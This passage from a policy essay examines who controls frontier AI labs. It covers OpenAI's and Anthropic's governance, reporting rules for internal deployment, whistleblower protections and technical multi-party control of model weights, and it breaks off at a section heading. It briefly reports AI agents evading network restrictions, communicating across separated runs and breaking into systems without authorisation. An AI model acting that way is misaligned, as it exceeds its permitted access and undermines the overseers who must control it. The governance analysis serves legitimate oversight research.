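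This is only one case, and the board weakened its position by explaining so little and having no lasting successor ready. A board that published its evidence and had a respected replacement might have kept its staff. Automation could also change the result, in either direction. If AI did most of the research, a walkout would matter less, and a board that controlled the weights could withstand it. But if the AI systems obeyed the chief executive, the board might dismiss someone who still controlled the whole workforce.

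### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The old nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the equity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
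- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
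- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than anything in place in 2023. The committee can stop a model without causing a dispute over who runs the company, and elected officials can object if OpenAI tries to weaken the terms.

The main weakness is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, notes that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and says that Altman selected the current board. If two independent boards each had a 30 per cent chance of objecting to an abuse, the chance that at least one objected would be 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²). If the same people sit on both, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. Two outside directors help, but the other directors can outvote them.

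Fried also has nearly the opposite worry, that directors who guard a mission may face too few restraints. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he compares OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales by its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had been trying to prevent.

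Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left. The comparison is good on that point but weaker on the cost to investors, because Unilever's loss of $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the decision coincided with its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business. In both cases, the guardians lost because someone else controlled what they needed. Unilever owned the ice cream business, and OpenAI's employees could take their skills elsewhere.

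The conditions might not last, either. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the conditions.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on, tried to enforce its original mission in court. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him, and the new structure stayed in place. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. The public learned more from this testimony about why the board dismissed him as chief executive than from the board's own announcement in 2023, but only two and a half years after the dismissal.

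### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began with a different design, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise from one of five to three. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

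According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one director resigned in May and that the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. The board then had three trust appointees and three other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who breaks ties; his sister Daniela, the president; and an investors' representative. For about five months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, though the trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

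Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything shareholders disliked, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of this shareholder power, since trustees who fear removal are unlikely to do anything reckless, though that fear may also deter them from brave decisions.

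The share listing gave the founders much more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single new share, Class F, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, based on figures from the filing in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Selling more stock does not dilute Class F, and the founders could give away nearly all their other shares and still control Anthropic.

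If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among holders of Class A, the ordinary shares. Public investors have real influence in that case, but otherwise they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Class F ends once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

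*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms from the final prospectus that the trust keeps its four of the seven board seats, although one of the four needs an additional approval. Four directors are enough to dismiss a chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore have to act through directors, and can do little about misuse that neither they nor the directors hear about.

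The founders may also be able to get around the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that they can overrule it if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain matters. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Needing the employees' agreement is some protection against the founders acting alone, but employees who own stock would have a financial reason to side with the founders if the trust wanted an expensive delay.

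Critics cited in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) worry more about pressure from the stock market. The founders' majority largely protects Anthropic from a shareholder revolt. Even Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, hold non-voting shares. Contracts may put more pressure on the company than votes. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay those bills through a short pause, but a long one would be very expensive. Some of its suppliers also finance it, though Zinner adds that suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

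### The promise to pause

A company's voluntary promise lasts only as long as its directors want to keep it, as Anthropic's promise to pause on its own shows. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. That month, Anthropic replaced the promise with recommendations for the whole industry and a narrower commitment for a company far ahead of its rivals. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, but the trust could not veto the change and its appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The episode is therefore little evidence of what a trust-controlled board would do.

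Anthropic has also split acrimoniously with the safety movement that helped create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A critic could argue that a developer that warns about the dangers of AI should not drop such a promise while racing to build more powerful systems.

Anthropic's October filing contains a partial answer to that argument. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but thinks other measures to slow development are useless unless the whole industry adopts them. That is reasonable if rivals would take the lead. However, Mowshowitz also reads the filing as putting self-improving AI at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, so the company could hardly deny that it is racing. Whether a careful company should race is still open to dispute. Outside critics had no vote on it,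 and investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

### The commitment of 29 September

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities would give boards at more companies a role. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give a team the authority to prevent unintended hacking, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the findings.

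Trump called the safety commitments "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) mainly objects that no public authority receives the audit reports. At Meta, for example, an auditor would report to a committee of directors whom Zuckerberg has the votes to elect. If the committee ignored the report, it might be known only to people who wanted to keep it secret.

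The audits could still help, because an outside auditor would give staff a way to warn directors without going through executives. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and executives wanted testing to move faster. Delaware courts can also hold directors liable if they knowingly ignore a written warning.

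The commitment's audits cover what models do but not who commands them, which is also the main gap in the companies' own safety frameworks. The signers did leave room for more, in a line quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A law could add penalties and a public recipient for the reports, and could extend the audits to cover who used the models and why.

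### Stronger rules, applied to November 2023

Other industries have rules that bind owners and directors more tightly. Legislators could adapt four of them.

Independent directors could have a veto over specific decisions, such as removing a model's safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's safety committee already has a similar power over releases. The veto would restrain a chief executive only if someone else chose the directors and paid for their staff.

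Fitness tests are common in banking. In Britain and the European Union, anyone who wants 10 per cent or more of a bank needs a regulator's approval, and regulators vet senior managers too. With a similar test for AI companies, regulators could reject an owner with a record of deceiving boards. Officials could also use it to keep out people they disliked, which is a serious drawback given the Federal Communications Commission's threats to broadcasters.

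A voting cap limits one holder's votes, however many shares that person owns. German law limited every Volkswagen shareholder to 20 per cent of the votes until the European Court of Justice ruled against the cap in 2007. A similar cap would end one-person control of Meta and SpaceX. It would need to treat allied shareholders as one holder, or founders could split their votes among friends and family.

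The state could also own part of a company, as Sanders proposes, or hold a golden share, which gives it a veto over named decisions and often little else. The Trump administration has a golden share in U.S. Steel. Such a share suits a narrow purpose, such as blocking the transfer of model weights abroad, but it becomes less safe as the list of decisions grows.

| Proposal | What it would have changed in November 2023 |
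|---|---|
| Independent directors with a veto | They could have blocked a particular release without dismissing anybody. They could not have kept Altman out |
| Fitness test | Nothing if it covered only owners, because Altman held no direct stake. If it covered chief executives, a regulator could have examined the board's complaints before he returned |
| Voting cap | Nothing, because no shareholder vote decided the matter |
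| Public stake | Probably little. A government with money in OpenAI would have shared the investors' wish to keep the staff |
| Golden share | If it covered changes of leadership, the state could have blocked Altman's return, or his dismissal |

None of these rules would have stopped the employees from leaving for Microsoft. California does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, and Buterin, who wants to spread knowledge between companies, would end such agreements everywhere. A veto over particular acts looks the most useful, because staff are less likely to resign over a delayed release than over the loss of a popular leader. Voting caps and fitness tests would have done little at OpenAI in 2023, but they address the problem at Meta and SpaceX, where the board could not have begun to remove the leader.

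### How to tell whether a board binds

It is hard to tell whether a board that never visibly overrules its chief executive is restraining them. The chief executive may avoid bad proposals because the directors would reject them, or the directors may approve whatever they are given. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a strong board has a 30 per cent chance each year of visibly overruling its chief executive and having the decision last, and a weak board has a 5 per cent chance. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be about 86 per cent confident that the board is strong after seeing one such decision, about 42 per cent after a year without one, and about 18 per cent after five years without one. With any similar rates, one such decision is much stronger evidence than one year without one.

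To show that a board or trust can restrain company leaders, a refusal would have to make the company give something up, go against the chief executive's known wishes, and still be in force months later, with the directors who made it still in office. OpenAI's board met the first two conditions in 2023 but not the last two. Anthropic's trustees could provide evidence by replacing a director against the founders' wishes, and by publishing the trust agreement so that outsiders can see who could reverse the decision. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with comments from the trust, and Daniela Amodei writes in its foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". A list of decisions that trustees or directors had changed would be more useful than these comments.

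On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman described the company as "pacing our progress", which sounds as if management made the decision. If the Foundation's committee had ordered it over his objections, the halt would be the best evidence so far that a board can bind a frontier developer.

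## Can outsiders see how a company uses its own models?

When OpenAI halted its rollout in September, the public was bound to find out because customers were expecting the model. Outsiders get no such signal when a company deploys a model internally, so the company can use it for months before anyone else knows it exists.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, drew early attention to companies' internal use of their models in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might never release some of them. The paper had few examples because companies published so little, but OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Better evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published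 data on how the company's models have improved since 2023, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders now know that these models exist, but not who uses them or for what. Kaplan shared the data voluntarily, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

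### What insiders can do that customers cannot

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public release. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and they reach it through an interface that logs and limits what they do. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some employees can rewrite the model's background instructions or connect it to other systems. The model may be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs.

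These freedoms are useful for research, and most employees with them presumably do ordinary work. But someone would need the same freedoms to build a secret loyalty into a model, or to get help that the public version would refuse. In one of Apollo's scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. Unlike ordinary corporate abuse, this might leave no written record.

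Outsiders might also miss a sudden jump in capability if it comes from better software, because the company wouldn't need a new data centre that somebody could notice. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and suppose that an internal model raises this to nine times. Progress that used to take a year would then take six months, and a regulator who received a report every three months would miss six months' worth of progress at the old pace between reports. The speed-up is hypothetical, but Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems.

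### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that apply to companies' internal use of their own models. California's are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's are in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is *S. 8828*. The EU has its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act.

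| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | The same, if a model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they report on internal use | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Mainly a high-level account of their safety processes |
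| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts | When the provider judges that something material has changed |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the type of incident |
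| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither state requires a company to report who has access to its internal models or what it uses its computing power for, and Kwon and Casper describe no such duty in the EU rules. New York comes closest to asking about people, because it requires a list of owners. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, but a listed one must name only those with 50 per cent or more. Now that Anthropic is listed, its filing might name nobody, unless the office counts the votes from its founders' special share as an ownership interest.

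The state laws also define catastrophic risk too narrowly to cover most abuses of power. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If an executive personally directed a model's cyberattack on a rival or a ministry, the attack would seem to fall outside that last category because a human oversaw it. The summaries therefore mostly cover models that act on their own.

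Kwon and Casper find three further gaps, the first of which is scope. The state laws require developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. European law covers systems put into service for the provider's "own use", which probably includes most internal models that do real work. But the EU requires detailed model reports when a model is placed on the market, so for internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see little more than the general framework.

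Internal models can change daily through further training and new connections to other systems. Companies decide when these changes are together significant enough to require a report, and could avoid reporting by treating each change as too small.

Finally, regulators in California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither state's law gives them an independent way to check what a company writes. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

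Both states considered stronger rules. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 made the internal risk assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. In New York, the version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The final text has neither provision. But it lets the new office add reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so New York could ask for access lists without passing another law.

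Federal opposition could still weaken the state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress, however, could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

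### Models below the threshold

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold already misses some of the best models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so the company counts operations in much the same way as the law.

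SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The law covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the compute threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that Mythos and Fable may well be above it. But the quarterly summaries have to cover only the developer's "frontier models", as the law defines them. A covered company could use a very capable model internally and leave it out of the summaries because training it took less compute than the threshold. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

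The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. If the same capability takes a third as many operations each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. The EU's lower threshold would therefore cover models of that capability for about two years longer, after which they would fall below it too.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, though the legislature would have to make the change. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how a model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work, or whether it has reduced safeguards or access to sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk much better than a count of operations, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. It may be best to use a company's revenue or research spending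 to decide whether it is covered, and then apply the duties to its most capable models, however much computing power they took.

### When OpenAI understood its own agents

A company may not know what is happening inside it either. OpenAI's engineers took from May to July 2026 to understand the unauthorised traffic from their own agents. By then, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broken into parts of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on it on 21 September, about four months after the first signs.

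Legal deadlines would not necessarily have shortened this delay. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and OpenAI could argue that in May it had discovered only odd traffic. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Whether these events met the legal definition is also debatable, because it covers deception by a model only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public could not settle this by requesting OpenAI's report from California, if there was one, because the law keeps incident reports out of public records.

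After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evidence was already in the company's files, but nobody had put it together. Logs are only useful if someone reads them, and these cases involved models the companies were trying to watch. An executive misusing a model would have a reason to keep anyone from reading the logs.

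### Evaluators and whistleblowers

In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said details still had to be worked out.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track key measurements. Anthropic has published a first set of figures on how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. No evaluator working inside either company on these terms appears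 to have published a report yet.

Even if both companies keep their word, the evaluators will be there to study risks from models. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice that the chief executive has a private version, but would be more likely to if the agreement made checking for one part of the job. The agreement should also let evaluators tell the public if the company restricts their access, because otherwise the company could quietly withdraw what it had promised.

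Employees are the other likely source of a warning. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint. Directors and officers see the complaints every quarter, except anyone accused in a complaint. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

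These protections are serious, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learned that an executive was using an unrestricted model to plan a political campaign would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but the executive might not have broken any law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, a general directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it also does not help if the conduct is legal.

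Whistleblowing also works less well when fewer people know about an abuse. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. With three, it is about 27 per cent. An executive who replaces researchers with AI agents reduces the number of possible witnesses without threatening anyone.

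### What a report on control would contain

A report aimed at preventing concentration of power would start with the people who control the models. It would need four kinds of information that current rules don't cover.

| Information | What it would show | Nearest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Who can use, alter or copy each unreleased model, and who approved it | The tiered internal access policies that Stix and colleagues recommend |
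| Unrestricted versions | Which versions lack normal safeguards, why they exist and when they will be deleted | Descriptions of safeguards in companies' safety frameworks |
| Computing use | Which people and projects use the most computing power | Anthropic's voluntary figures |
| Standing instructions | What long-running agents have been told to do, by whom, and whose orders they must follow | The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |

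Standing instructions matter because an agent can keep carrying out an order long after the person who gave it has moved on. If someone tells a code-review agent to let one executive's changes through unchecked, that instruction may be the only written record of the arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for such instructions, as for any other important decision.

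*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for reporting computing use. Companies would log each job's owner or account, chip type, hours used and, where relevant, model. Every two weeks they would publish the share of computing that went to each type of work, and a third party would audit the figures. Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, because the law penalises false statements about it, and later move them to documents that carry greater liability, such as financial reports. They admit that executives might still lie, and that a conspiracy might go on without the leadership's knowledge.

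They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, which requires only totals. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. But 6 per cent of a million chips is 60,000, enough for a small group with bad intentions. They also propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to computing use. A project with 0.1 per cent of that computing power would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any one report (1 − 0.999^30), and about a 54 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a year's 26 reports. The company could still describe the project misleadingly. An auditor looking for abuses of power should therefore read the logs by user, starting with senior executives and anyone they have exempted from the usual rules.

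### Trade secrets and security

Companies will object that such reports would expose their trade secrets, and some reports would. A rival could learn a lot from seeing where a competitor had moved its computing power. But the public doesn't need everything an inspector needs. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before testing on people, as Kwon and Casper point out. Under the system that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a supervisor would read the full record while the public got a summary. The company could withhold details if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide that the record existed.

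Security is a better objection. A list of everyone who can copy the weights of an unreleased model would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service deciding whom to bribe or blackmail. The company could keep the names on its premises for inspectors to read, and send the regulator only the number of people with access, their job titles, and any changes to either. The numbers alone could give the regulator a good reason to visit, for example if the group with access to the best model shrank from 200 people to four.

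It also matters which officials read the reports. New York's office may pass summaries of internal risk assessments to other government bodies, and these could reveal a company's best unreleased model to a president who wanted it. Sending the reports to a legislative committee as well as an executive agency would make it harder for one official to use them privately. It would not help outsiders see what a company's strongest models do for federal agencies. Both state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, so the summaries can leave that work out.

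## Can control of a model be split by technical means?

Even a regulator who reads every report on how a company uses its models may learn of an abuse only after it happens. Multi-party control could prevent the abuse by requiring several independent parties to consent to a use of the model beforehand. A chief executive can break a contract that requires this consent. If the model's weights stay locked until enough of the parties agree, the chief executive has to persuade them or defeat the lock.

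### Two people for every request

The simplest method is two-party control. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* compared it to a vault that two people open with two keys, and argued for using it on every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. According to a 2025 Anthropic report on the company's security measures, an employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and asks a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval, along with encryption and detailed logging, among its protections for unreleased weights.

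Two-party control makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a hacker with one employee's account, to get the weights. This is useful because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, many teams work on a large model and many people end up able to reach its weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

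These measures weren't designed to stop executives. In May 2025, the month this security standard took effect, Anthropic amended it to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore didn't cover the people who would be asking for approval. The approver also works for the company and may find it hard to refuse the chief executive. OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its "direct approval", which blocks outsiders but leaves the decision with OpenAI.

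### Any three of five

Outsiders have a real veto only if the company can't unlock the weights without them. One way to arrange this is to encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several holders. Using physical locks instead would be clumsy. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

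Shamir's solution, threshold secret sharing, lets any k of n holders recover a secret, such as an encryption key. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. To require three holders, a computer treats the key as a number and picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the parabola and read off the key, but two can't, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both of their points.

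Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is q(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can then calculate:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

For a threshold of k holders, the highest power of x is k − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that k − 1 holders together learn nothing about the key.

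Now suppose that each holder would independently abuse the key with a probability of 10 per cent. The chance that at least three of the five would do so is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

This is about 0.9 per cent, against 10 per cent for a single holder. If each holder is also unreachable 5 per cent of the time, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Holders needed | Chance that enough would abuse the key | Chance that too few can be reached |
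|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Almost all the protection against abuse comes from the holders' independence. If one person appoints all five and chooses loyal friends, they will tend to abuse the key together, and the chance of abuse rises back towards 10 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all five act as one, the chance of abuse is about 5.4 per cent. The number of shares each person has also matters. Shamir describes a version for signing company cheques in which an executive gets one share, a vice-president two and the president three. Signing takes three shares, so the president can sign alone.

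Holders can also lock themselves out. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to cancel an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three keys (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). According to heise online's *WTF*, the association seemed to consider collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. For the new election, it required only two of the three keys. With the probabilities used above, that change would cut the chance of a lock-out from about 14 to 0.7 per cent, but raise the chance of collusion from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent.

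A company would probably want a backup of a model that was very expensive to train, but a backup that could be used without the shared key would defeat the purpose of splitting the key. No frontier developer appears to have announced that outsiders hold shares of the key to its weights.

### Hardware that runs only approved code

Even if three honest holders unlock the weights for a legitimate purpose, whoever runs the machine could copy them once they are decrypted. Secure hardware is meant to prevent this. It creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how such hardware can run a model. Combined with secret sharing, it could work like this:

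1. The key-holders review a program and record its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form.
3. When the machine starts, the hardware takes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report with a secret built into the chip.
4. The key-holders check the report and release their shares only if the fingerprint matches.
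5. The hardware decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the program there, with debugging tools disabled.

Cloud services can already do step 4 automatically for a single owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model could keep its weights in such a system from the start of training, so that they are not "directly accessible even to the model owner itself". This would restrain a chief executive much more than two-party control does.

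There has been one encouraging trial with a developer and a government body. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The hardware hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and certified that it had run only the code both had approved. The evaluation took under two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which was already public and is tiny by current standards. Beers and Toner say that evaluating the largest models this way would take significant engineering work.

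Lost speed is now a weaker objection to confidential computing than it was. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with confidential computing on and off. The protections slowed running a model by about 1 to 3 per cent when the software was well configured, and by 30 to 40 per cent in some badly configured cases. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. The paper did not test whether the protections were secure, or measure work spread across several machines, which frontier training requires.

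Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists candidate security projects from February 2026, including a study of using secure hardware throughout model research and a pilot in which even researchers would reach models only through a controlled interface. The company instead chose a mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify which model produced an output.

A more radical proposal, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), would train and run a model across many participants without the full weights ever existing in one place. Each participant holds one part of the model, and the system regularly changes neighbouring parts in ways that cancel out. In simplified form, if one part multiplies its input by A and the next multiplies by B, the system can replace A and B with TA and BT⁻¹, where T is a random invertible matrix. The combined result is still BA, but an old copy of one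 part no longer fits a new copy of the other. A thief who collects the parts one at a time therefore can't assemble the model, though the participants still could if they all pooled their parts at the same moment.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

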